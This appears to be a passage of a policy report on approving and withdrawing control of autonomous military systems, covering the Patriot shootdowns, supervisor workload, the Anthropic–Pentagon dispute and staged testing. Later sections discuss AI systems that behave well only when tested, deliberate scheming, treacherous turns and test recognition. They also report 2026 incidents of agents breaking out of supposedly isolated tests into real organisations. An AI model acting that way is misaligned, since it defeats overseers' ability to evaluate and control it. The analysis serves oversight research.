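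Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, has since said that the $350 billion defence version "is not going to happen". He thought a version of about $100 billion had better prospects, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. Democrats take over both chambers in January, which will make a Republican bill even harder to pass. Support for the command in the annual defence bill also looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

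The similar command for robotic and autonomous systems in the Senate's version of that bill would be the first new combatant command since the government re-established Space Command in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The Air & Space Forces Association, which lobbies for the Air Force and Space Force, urged senators to remove the provision. It argues that uncrewed aircraft belong with the crewed aircraft they fight beside, and that a separate command would slow their development (AFA, 2026). The association has an interest in keeping uncrewed aircraft in the Air Force, but its argument fits the new uncrewed combat jets, which are meant to fly with crewed fighters.

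Mark Cancian of CSIS made a similar distinction in an interview relayed by The Daily Beast. He thought a central agency could sensibly develop drones and hand them to the services, as the Missile Defense Agency does with its systems, but he called central control of drone operations "a very bad idea". Experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft expect the new command to add redundancy and waste.

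A single buyer could make it easier to share accident reports and set common test standards. It could also put the same software into aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, so one fault could disable more machines. West and Strasiser want each regional command to choose its own mix of systems. That would limit shared faults only if the mixes used different software, because a Pacific fleet and a European fleet running the same planner could still fail at the same time.

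## Supervising the system and taking control back

Suppose one officer supervises a dozen uncrewed boats guarding a harbour, and one of them turns toward a ferry. She can prevent a collision only if she sees the turn, knows that the vessel ahead is a ferry, and has time to act. She also needs enough experience to tell a mistake from a sensible detour, and the authority to stop the boat without first asking a superior. The boat must also have something safe to do once she has stopped it.

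An approver can test them together by staging such a fault without warning the supervisor and timing how long the boat takes to become safe. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed, but it sets no time limit, so a grant of control should include one.

### Why people stop checking

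Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Someone may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in a 1999 experiment. Students did a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that alerted them to events needing attention. Everyone also had gauges that were always right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

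Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. In a related simulator study, airline pilots who got a false engine-fire message shut the engine down even though the other instruments looked normal, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. Follow-up work found that two-person crews did no better than individuals, so adding a second officer may not help much. Telling people they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions did reduce errors.

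These were simulations, so the percentages won't carry over to a command post. But an approver can measure the bias there by inserting recommendations known to be bad into exercises and counting how many the supervisors catch. The approver can also compare how often officers accept the tool's recommendations with how often the tool is right. If tests show that 5 per cent of its recommendations are wrong and officers reject only 2 per cent, they are accepting at least 3 bad recommendations in every 100 the tool makes.

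### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can engage aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries apparently destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. A third friendly aircraft bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it.

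The first loss was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. Its flight path met the criteria stored in the Patriot's computer for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot's crew saw what looked like a missile heading for them. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device that should have replied to an electronic request for the Tornado to identify itself. The command found that the Patriot's crew had fired in perceived self-defence, in line with existing procedures and rules.

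The crew couldn't tell a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from an enemy aircraft that didn't reply. American radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the battery to hold fire, but the batteries had little or no contact with them, according to MIT Technology Review. Coalition control of the sky did give the crew one reason for doubt. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test chief, pointed out that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British (Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). Anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft, so an Iraqi one was unlikely. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

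The British board of inquiry concluded that the computer's classification criteria were too broad for the known Iraqi threat, and that both these criteria and the rules of engagement contributed to the accident. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing. The delay would have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the firing crew if the target had been a real missile.

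On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the computer had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and officers ordered the launchers to "ready" while they considered what to do. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, even though a person was in charge throughout and had not decided to shoot.

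The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, reviewed the incidents and found that the system operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control, according to SpaceNews. The identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the board, which was puzzled that nobody had fixed it (Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

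Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, said the report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. If that is right, and the Tornado's crew also followed procedure, then the design and the procedure were at fault, and disciplining the crew wouldn't have prevented the next accident.

Even rare errors matter when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles, as buses outnumbered troop carriers in the earlier example. Suppose a war involves 40,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, and the software recognises every missile but mistakes 1 in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile. It will report 14 missiles, 4 of which will be friendly aircraft. Testers could correctly report a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, but a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

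### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Suppose each vehicle asks its supervisor for a decision every 10 minutes on average, and each decision takes 30 seconds. If N is the number of vehicles, the share of the supervisor's time they take up is

u = N × 0.5 / 10 = N / 20

Twelve vehicles fill 60 per cent of the time and 20 fill all of it. An approver might conclude that 18 or 19 would be fine, but requests don't arrive evenly. Two vehicles may ask at once, and the second has to wait. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly s seconds, the average wait before the supervisor starts on one is

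W = u × s / (2(1 − u))

If decision times vary widely around the same average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), the waits double.

| Vehicles | Share of time filled | Average wait, every decision 30 s | Average wait, decision times vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 23 s | 45 s |
| 16 | 80% | 60 s | 2 min |
| 18 | 90% | 2 min 15 s | 4 min 30 s |
| 19 | 95% | 4 min 45 s | 9 min 30 s |

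(The formula assumes that vehicles keep asking at the same rate while they wait, so it overstates the longest delays somewhat.)

Averages also hide the longest waits. When a supervisor has 12 vehicles and her decision times vary, about 27 per cent of requests wait more than a minute. If the grant requires her to start on 95 per cent of requests within a minute, she can supervise only four vehicles.

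Assuming that requests for help arrive at random is optimistic, because a jammer or a shared software fault can make every vehicle need help at once. At 30 seconds per request, the last of 12 vehicles would then wait five and a half minutes. Thirty seconds may also be too short for someone who has to remember where that vehicle was and what it was doing. An approver should set the number of vehicles from the worst minute in an exercise, and specify what a vehicle does if nobody answers, for example whether it continues as planned or holds fire and circles.

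Too little work is also a problem for supervisors. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Someone supervising vehicles that almost never send a request for help may be slow to notice when one needs help but hasn't sent a request.

### Ways to withdraw control

Users can withdraw control from the AI system briefly or permanently. Run-time assurance can enforce some limits automatically, but the methods below carry out a person's decision, which in some cases is made in advance.

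| Method | In flight | At sea | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Ends the task, but the aircraft must keep flying, usually to a holding point | Cuts speed, after which the ship drifts or holds position | May never arrive |
| Return home | Works while fuel lasts and the route is clear | May take days | Works if the route is stored on board and the vehicle can navigate without satellites |
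| Lapse of permission after a set time | Removes permission to attack while the aircraft flies on | The same | Works, because the clock is on board |
| Narrower operating envelope | Keeps the aircraft out of, say, cloud or crowded airspace | Lowers the speed limit or closes some waters | New limits may not arrive, but stored ones apply |
| Grounding the fleet | Stops take-offs; aircraft already up have to land | Keeps ships in port; those at sea need a safe route back | Reaches bases, but perhaps not vehicles already out |

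A stop command should specify what the vehicle must stop doing. It is safe to stop attacking in nearly every situation, but stopping movement in a shipping lane can be deadly. If one button does both, a supervisor who doubts a target may hesitate to press it for fear of stopping the boat in front of a tanker. Vehicles must also check that a stop command is genuine, because an enemy could send a fake one.

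The fallback can itself cause harm, as it did when a robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco. A drone that breaks off while shielding a crewed fighter leaves the pilot exposed, and one that suddenly leaves a tight formation may hit its neighbour. Testers therefore need to trigger the fallback during each kind of task.

Returning home has risks. An enemy can follow a drone to its base, and a hundred drones that lose their links together may all head for the same runway. Even an orderly grounding takes time. If 12 aircraft land three minutes apart, the last touches down 33 minutes after the first, so all of them need to carry enough fuel to wait that long.

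Letting permission expire is the most dependable way to take back control of a jammed system because it needs no message. If permission to attack expires five minutes after the last renewal, a jet flying at 250 metres per second could travel 75 kilometres and still attack. A shorter limit reduces that distance but lets an enemy disarm the jet with a shorter burst of jamming. A person should send each renewal, because an automatic one shows only that the radio works.

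### Updates that should reopen an approval

An update can return control to a system that nobody has examined. The size of the change in the code is a poor guide, because the numbers that made the Patriot treat a Tornado as a missile were settings. A useful rule is to ask whether the update could change what the system chooses, what its supervisor sees or how someone stops it. On that rule, these changes should reopen an approval:

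- a retrained policy, even if the training method is the same;
- a new sensor, or new software for recognising what a sensor detects;
- changed thresholds, target descriptions or firing zones;
- any change to the stop command, the lost-link rule or the clock that ends a permission;
- a display that ranks or hides recommendations differently.

A map update that adds a radio mast probably doesn't need a fresh approval, but one that moves the edge of a firing zone does. Reviewers should compare each version with the last version they approved. If they compare it only with the previous version, twenty small updates can add up to a different system without any of them looking important.

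There may not be time for a full review during a war. If an update corrects a dangerous fault, the approver could allow it for a few days under tighter operating limits, or order operators to go back to the last approved version while testing continues. Going back works only if someone has kept the old version and it still runs with the current data and radios.

A move to a new place can call for the same review, since the Patriot's generic criteria didn't suit Iraq.

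### When the old crews are gone

Withdrawing a system also gets harder the longer a force relies on it. The Ukrainian unit that used Swarmer's software needed three people for a mission that had taken nine. If it lost the software a year later, it might still have only three, and training six more would take time. If an air force cut its drone pilots from 60 to 10 and its school could train 12 every six months, replacing the 50 would take five courses, or two and a half years.

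A commander in that position may keep a faulty system running because the only alternative is to operate without one. An approver can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of crews to practise without the system, and by making units carry out some exercises with it switched off. This costs money, and its value is hard to see until someone has to ground the fleet.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, shows how long withdrawing an AI system can take. In March 2026 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In late July a government lawyer said the department intended to finish by 30 September, almost seven months after the order (The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*). A court case complicated the process, so the delay wasn't purely technical.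 But the department had used its dedicated version of Claude for only about a year, and other suppliers were available.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon removed Claude because it disagreed with Anthropic about who may limit a system's use. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Most of these facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

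Anthropic said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly objected that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful operations. Its research chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to do that during an attack. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty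 in operations.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use Anthropic ruled out, illegal mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. That narrows the dispute, but the clause still matters because the next secretary could change the department's intentions while the contract is in force.

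On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and gone beyond what the first law allows, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Her order doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude.

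On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the second law. This law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026)). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and warned that the government could now designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

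The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but this ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Based on three earlier cases, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. The court doesn't appear to have decided on the request by early December.

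The two courts also looked at different stages of a model's development and use. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what users ask it. Anthropic's usage policy for the military is only a contractual promise. The D.C. Circuit was concerned with the earlier stage, when Anthropic trains a model to refuse certain tasks. Both descriptions are accurate, since a supplier may be unable to stop the copy in use but still have a great deal of influence over the next one.

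An approver can deal with much of that influence by testing. Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new model before use and can keep the old one until the new one passes. Tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, but that is true of any rare fault. Lin also recorded that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models.

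### NSPM-11's rule on suppliers

In June, while both cases were under way, NSPM-11 ordered the revision of the weapons directive and set a general rule. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, as summarised by Fudan University, links the clause directly to the Anthropic dispute.

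Such a rule makes sense even if every supplier means well. A remote off switch at a company's headquarters gives hackers a target, and an employee could use it by mistake during a battle. A company also can't see whether stopping a drone would leave soldiers unprotected. Civil aviation divides authority in a similar way. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the manufacturer could recommend a pause in flights, but regulators could order one.

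The rule is a problem if the supplier discovers a dangerous fault first, because the company can warn the government but can't switch the system off by itself. The memorandum doesn't require it, but a grant of control should name an official who receives such warnings at any hour, and set a deadline for that official to ground the system or record a reason for continuing.

It's less clear whether the rule covers limits set only by policy or contract. Anthropic's policy gave it no technical means of disabling anything, but a contract that lets a supplier end the service over a breach might count as the ability to "prevent use". The White House also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline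 Procurement* (2026), takes this to cover AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text doesn't explicitly go that far, but an agency could easily apply it that way.

Instead, the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce its bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance. The decision to withdraw a system would then often fall to the user who wants to keep it running.

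### What other developers accept

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These terms seem close to what Anthropic wanted, but "human responsibility" is a looser condition than a ban on fully autonomous weapons, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei, whose company competes directly with OpenAI, called the deal's technical safeguards "safety theater".

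Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days earlier. Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. That may be true of their executives, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Several technology trade associations also supported Anthropic.

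In October, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, because any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The risk seems real for safeguards that a company adds without telling its customer. The company and customer could write all other limits into the contract, including what the model will refuse to do, and test them before anyone relies on the system. That wouldn't have settled February's dispute, because the Pentagon knew exactly which limits Anthropic wanted and rejected them.

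## Whether good behaviour on small tasks justifies larger ones

Officials usually widen a system's control because it did well with less. For most faults this makes sense, since a drone that has patrolled for a year without hitting anything is a better candidate for harder work than one without that record. But some philosophers and AI researchers argue that this reasoning fails for very capable systems, because a system that would misuse a large role might have good reason to perform a small one perfectly.

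### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an imagined future with driverless trucks and military drones. These have some fatal accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the software smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. They release it, and it turns against them, because it had cooperated only while it was weak. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

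The turn can happen without a long-held plan. Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful, so it gets better at what everyone wanted. Once it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, doing so achieves the goal more fully. *Treacherous Turn*, a short article on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, adds a version in which cooperation and trade serve the system best until it can take what it wants by force.

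In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra describes how ordinary training might produce such a system. A company rewards a model for behaviour that human evaluators approve of. The evaluators sometimes make mistakes, and in those cases misleading them earns more reward than honesty. If the company penalises each deception it catches, the model may learn to deceive only where nobody will notice, and it will then pass every safety test. Cotra assumes the company races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions. She examines what follows from these assumptions without claiming they are true.

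Applied to a grant of control, the argument runs as follows. (A "conditional system" here means one that behaves well only while people are testing it, or while it is too weak to gain by behaving badly.)

1. A reliable system and a conditional system would both do well in tests.
2. A capable conditional system may be able to tell a test from real use.
3. Each wider grant of control offers options that the last one lacked.
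4. A good record therefore can't settle which of the two systems the approver has.

### What ten passes are worth

Suppose an approver starts with a 10 per cent chance that the system is conditional, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule updates the odds after a set of test results:

new odds = old odds × P(results if conditional) / P(results if reliable)

If both kinds of system always pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change, so the approver still faces a 10 per cent chance after watching a thousand perfect missions.

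Now suppose that a conditional system fails one test in ten, while a reliable one always passes. The chance that a conditional system passes ten tests in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the system passes all ten, the odds that it is conditional become 0.35 to 9, so the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

An approver won't know which of these assumptions is right. The last row of the table covers someone who thinks they are equally likely.

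| Assumption about conditional systems | Chance after 10 passes | Chance after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| They always pass | 10% | 10% |
| They fail one test in ten | 3.7% | About 3 in a million |
| Half always pass, half fail one test in ten | 7.0% | 5.3% |

In the last case, the first hundred passes rule out nearly all the systems that testing can catch, so further passes hardly help. The chance can't fall below about 5.3 per cent, because testing can't rule out the systems that always pass.

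Like the earlier reliability formulas, the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody changes the system between them. If developers retrain the system after each failure until it passes, they can't tell from the pass alone whether they fixed the fault or taught the system to recognise that test.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a general version of the first row. Let P_A(D) be the probability that system A produces a set of test results D. If P_A(D) = P_B(D) for every D the tests could produce, no analysis of those results can distinguish A from B, even if the two systems act quite differently elsewhere. This is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether real systems can meet the condition. Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests remain useful for finding failures and measuring behaviour in the conditions they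 cover.

### Whether conditional systems exist

Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained a small language model to comply perfectly when a prompt made clear that it was a test, but to behave differently when the prompt only implied this. The result shows that developers can build such a model, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. The less obvious tests exposed the difference, which gives testers some hope of detecting it.

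A system may behave well only in tests by accident. Santos-Grueiro notes that a model may have overfitted to some regular feature of its tests, with no strategy involved. For example, a drone might learn to recognise enemy trucks on a range where every target truck has fresh paint and every other vehicle is dusty. It would pass its tests there and fail in a city. Ordinary changes of location and equipment can expose this sort of fault, but a system that deliberately behaved well only in tests might adapt to them.

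Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that standard training would produce a deliberately deceptive model, one that performs well in training largely as a way of getting power later. The estimate applies only to a model somewhat more capable than people, with coherent goals and an understanding of its own situation, trained on long and varied real-world tasks.

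His main reason for concern is that many different goals would give such a model a reason to perform well. Whether its goal was to make money or prove theorems, it would benefit from passing its tests now and having more freedom later. Far fewer goals would make it perform well without that motive.

He also gives reasons to be less worried. A model that pretends has to do extra reasoning, which may make it worse at its tasks. Training may keep changing its goals even while it pretends, which would defeat the purpose of pretending. And before a model understands its situation well enough to pretend, training penalises such goals whenever they lead it to give up reward.

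The 25 per cent figure is an informed judgement, not based on a record of similar systems. If an approver used it as the initial probability that a system fails one test in ten, ten passes in a row would reduce that probability only to about 10 per cent.

### Recognising a test

The evidence that models can recognise tests is much firmer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested". The model also changed its approach to suit the kind of test, according to OpenAI's account of it. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quotes this finding. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that several leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not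 as well as people could.

A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave badly outside one, just as a person who recognises a driving examiner usually still drives safely alone. These results support the second premise of the argument, but they don't show that any particular model behaves worse when it isn't being tested.

Vehicle tests contain plenty of clues that they are tests. The US Air Force's missile tests, for example, took place over an empty desert, against targets that weren't physically there. But vehicle testers have an advantage over people who test chatbots with invented conversations. They can run a test where the vehicle will work, on an ordinary day, with the same operators and messages. A harbour patrol that is secretly an exercise may give the software exactly the same inputs as a real patrol. This doesn't work for testing an attack that nobody would order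 in peacetime.

### Options that the last step lacked

| Step | New option | How testers could offer it safely |
|---|---|---|
| From a simulated body to a real robot | Hitting a person | Use padded dummies |
| From a supervised vehicle to an unsupervised one | Acting when nobody can step in | Hide an observer who has a separate brake |
| From an unarmed aircraft to an armed one | Destroying a target of its own choosing | Load inert weapons, if the software can't tell |
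| From one vehicle to a fleet | Using many vehicles against the people who direct them | Use a simulation or a disarmed fleet |

The last row of the table is the hardest to test. A system that directs one boat has almost nothing to gain by disobeying, because its operators can sink the boat. A system that directs 1,000 armed vehicles might be able to stop anyone from taking back control, so nobody can test this realistically by giving it the vehicles and seeing what it does.

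Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to learn from safe situations how a system will act in dangerous ones, where a serious failure would leave them no second chance. Even if the first dangerous step goes well, each later one could still fail.

He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because people can sometimes be confident without a direct test. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. But both examples depend on other knowledge. Most people have long experience of human friendship. The Moon landing's engineers understood the physics, which was the same whether or not anyone was testing, but nobody yet understands large models that well.

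In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI with very unfamiliar motives could still turn down chances to seize power. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on this when the AI is smarter than people.

### Which systems the argument covers

Deliberate deception requires abilities that most of today's autonomous vehicles don't have. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) limits his concern to systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as military strategy or engineering. The systems must also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He first estimated the chance of such systems causing an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022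 raised it to more than 10 per cent.

A narrow flight controller isn't a system of this kind. Falco, the dogfighting agent, had no information about DARPA or what would happen to it after the contest, so it couldn't have behaved well just to get a real aircraft. Cotra similarly puts the simple programs that control video-game characters at the bottom of her scale of awareness. A ship's collision planner does compare possible futures, but only for routes over the next few minutes.

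Robots that run on large language models are closer to the kind of system this argument describes, because those models know a lot about computers, armies and AI testing. But a model can know about these subjects without planning to exploit them, and a robot that usually fails to screw in a light bulb is far from outperforming the best engineers. The argument applies most directly to a general model that interprets a commander's orders, plans for a whole fleet and exchanges messages with other systems. It therefore becomes more relevant at the later steps, where officials let the system control planning as well as movement.

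Many products will combine both kinds of software. A well-tested flight controller will carry out whatever commands a general planner sends it, so a thousand hours of good flying are no evidence about the planner. An approver should ask the supplier which component makes the long-range plans, what information that component has about its own testing, and which outside systems it can reach.

### Staged tests and what they catch

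*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main case that gradual expansion works. They argue that organisations don't hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved itself on less important ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before it runs anything important.

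Small tasks can reveal incompetence and a tendency to take orders too literally, the faults that cause most of the accidents described so far. Heron found Falco's habit of flying too low in this way, years before anyone put similar software in a fighter. But a system that behaves well only on small tasks would also behave well when buying paperclips, so its success there would not show that it could be trusted with larger tasks.

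Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use AI to help detect deception, and add other protections. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is.

Part of their confidence comes from civil markets, where Waymo had better safety results than Cruise and Uber's driverless unit and also did better commercially. They exclude military AI, and armed forces don't have the same incentives, because a navy has no customers to lose and judges for itself whether its ships are safe enough.

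Testers can also run far more tests than the examples above assume. Carlsmith points out that they can test an AI on a wide variety of safe inputs at computer speed, changing one detail at a time to see what causes bad behaviour. Suppose a conditional system fails only one disguised test in 1,000. After 3,000 independent passes, the chance that the system is conditional falls from 10 per cent to about 0.55 per cent. This is a strong reply only if the disguises work at least occasionally, because a conditional system that recognised every test would pass them all.

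### Looking inside the model

An inspector who examines how a model reaches its decisions can gain evidence that its behaviour doesn't provide. The inspector can measure patterns in the model's internal numbers or read the reasoning it writes down before acting.

Suppose that an inspection flags 80 per cent of conditional systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of reliable ones. If the starting chance is 10 per cent, a clear result lowers it to

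(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

and a flag raises it to 64 per cent. This works even if both kinds of system pass every behavioural test, so one decent inspection could be worth more than any number of extra missions.

Researchers cannot easily check whether the method catches 80 per cent. They can try it on models they have deliberately made conditional, but a model that became conditional during ordinary training might look different inside. The method may also stop working if developers train the model to pass it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, and it went on cheating without writing them down. An approver should therefore ask for an inspection that nobody used during training. Carlsmith also warns that a system much smarter than people might use concepts that inspectors can't follow at all.

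### Simulations that an agent can't recognise

Another proposal is to remove the clues. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, an online essay, suggests raising agents in simulated worlds where they never learn that they are in a simulation and probably lack the concepts to suspect it. Human judges watch the agents and read their thoughts, but send nothing back in. In the final test, one agent wins enough power to choose between dying to bring all the other agents back to life and ruling their world permanently. This would test whether an agent keeps power for itself, without endangering anyone outside the simulation.

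In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against a related idea, moving an AI through larger and larger simulations until it can't be sure whether it has reached reality. They say a very capable AI would notice when it had, because the real world contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist and far more computing power than the AI needs to run. For example, if the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, the market's response over the next day would involve a huge number of intelligent decisions that operators couldn't convincingly fake.

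These clues are available mainly to an AI with superhuman ability and wide access to the world. A fleet planner receives a limited stream of maps, messages and vehicle positions, and testers could replay a stream recorded during a real operation. The replay would become less convincing once the planner gave orders that differed from the original ones, because a simulator would have to invent what happened next. Still, fooling such a planner for an hour seems much easier than fooling a superintelligence for years.

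A more serious drawback of keeping an agent ignorant is that an agent that has never heard of computers or navies can't plan a naval operation. Cotra similarly says that hiding every clue from a model would sharply reduce its economic value. Developers would have to teach the agent about the real world after it passed, and that training could change it. A pass would then mostly be evidence about the design and the training method, which is much weaker than evidence about the system an approver is considering.

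### The 2026 incidents at AI laboratories

In 2026, AI agents reached real systems during tests. OpenAI found on 20 July that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified the cause. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test would score them. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three of Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests.

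Later in the year, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

None of these cases was a treacherous turn, because the agents misbehaved during tests instead of waiting for a larger role. Their developers eventually found out. GPT-6.1 Astra is also an example of staged testing working, since OpenAI found the problem before release. If a retrained version passes the same tests, however, OpenAI will have to work out whether retraining removed the behaviour or only made it harder to see.

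The incidents show that a test can cause harm and that people can be wrong about how well they have isolated a system. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first, which is a poor sign for plans that rely on supervisors noticing in time.

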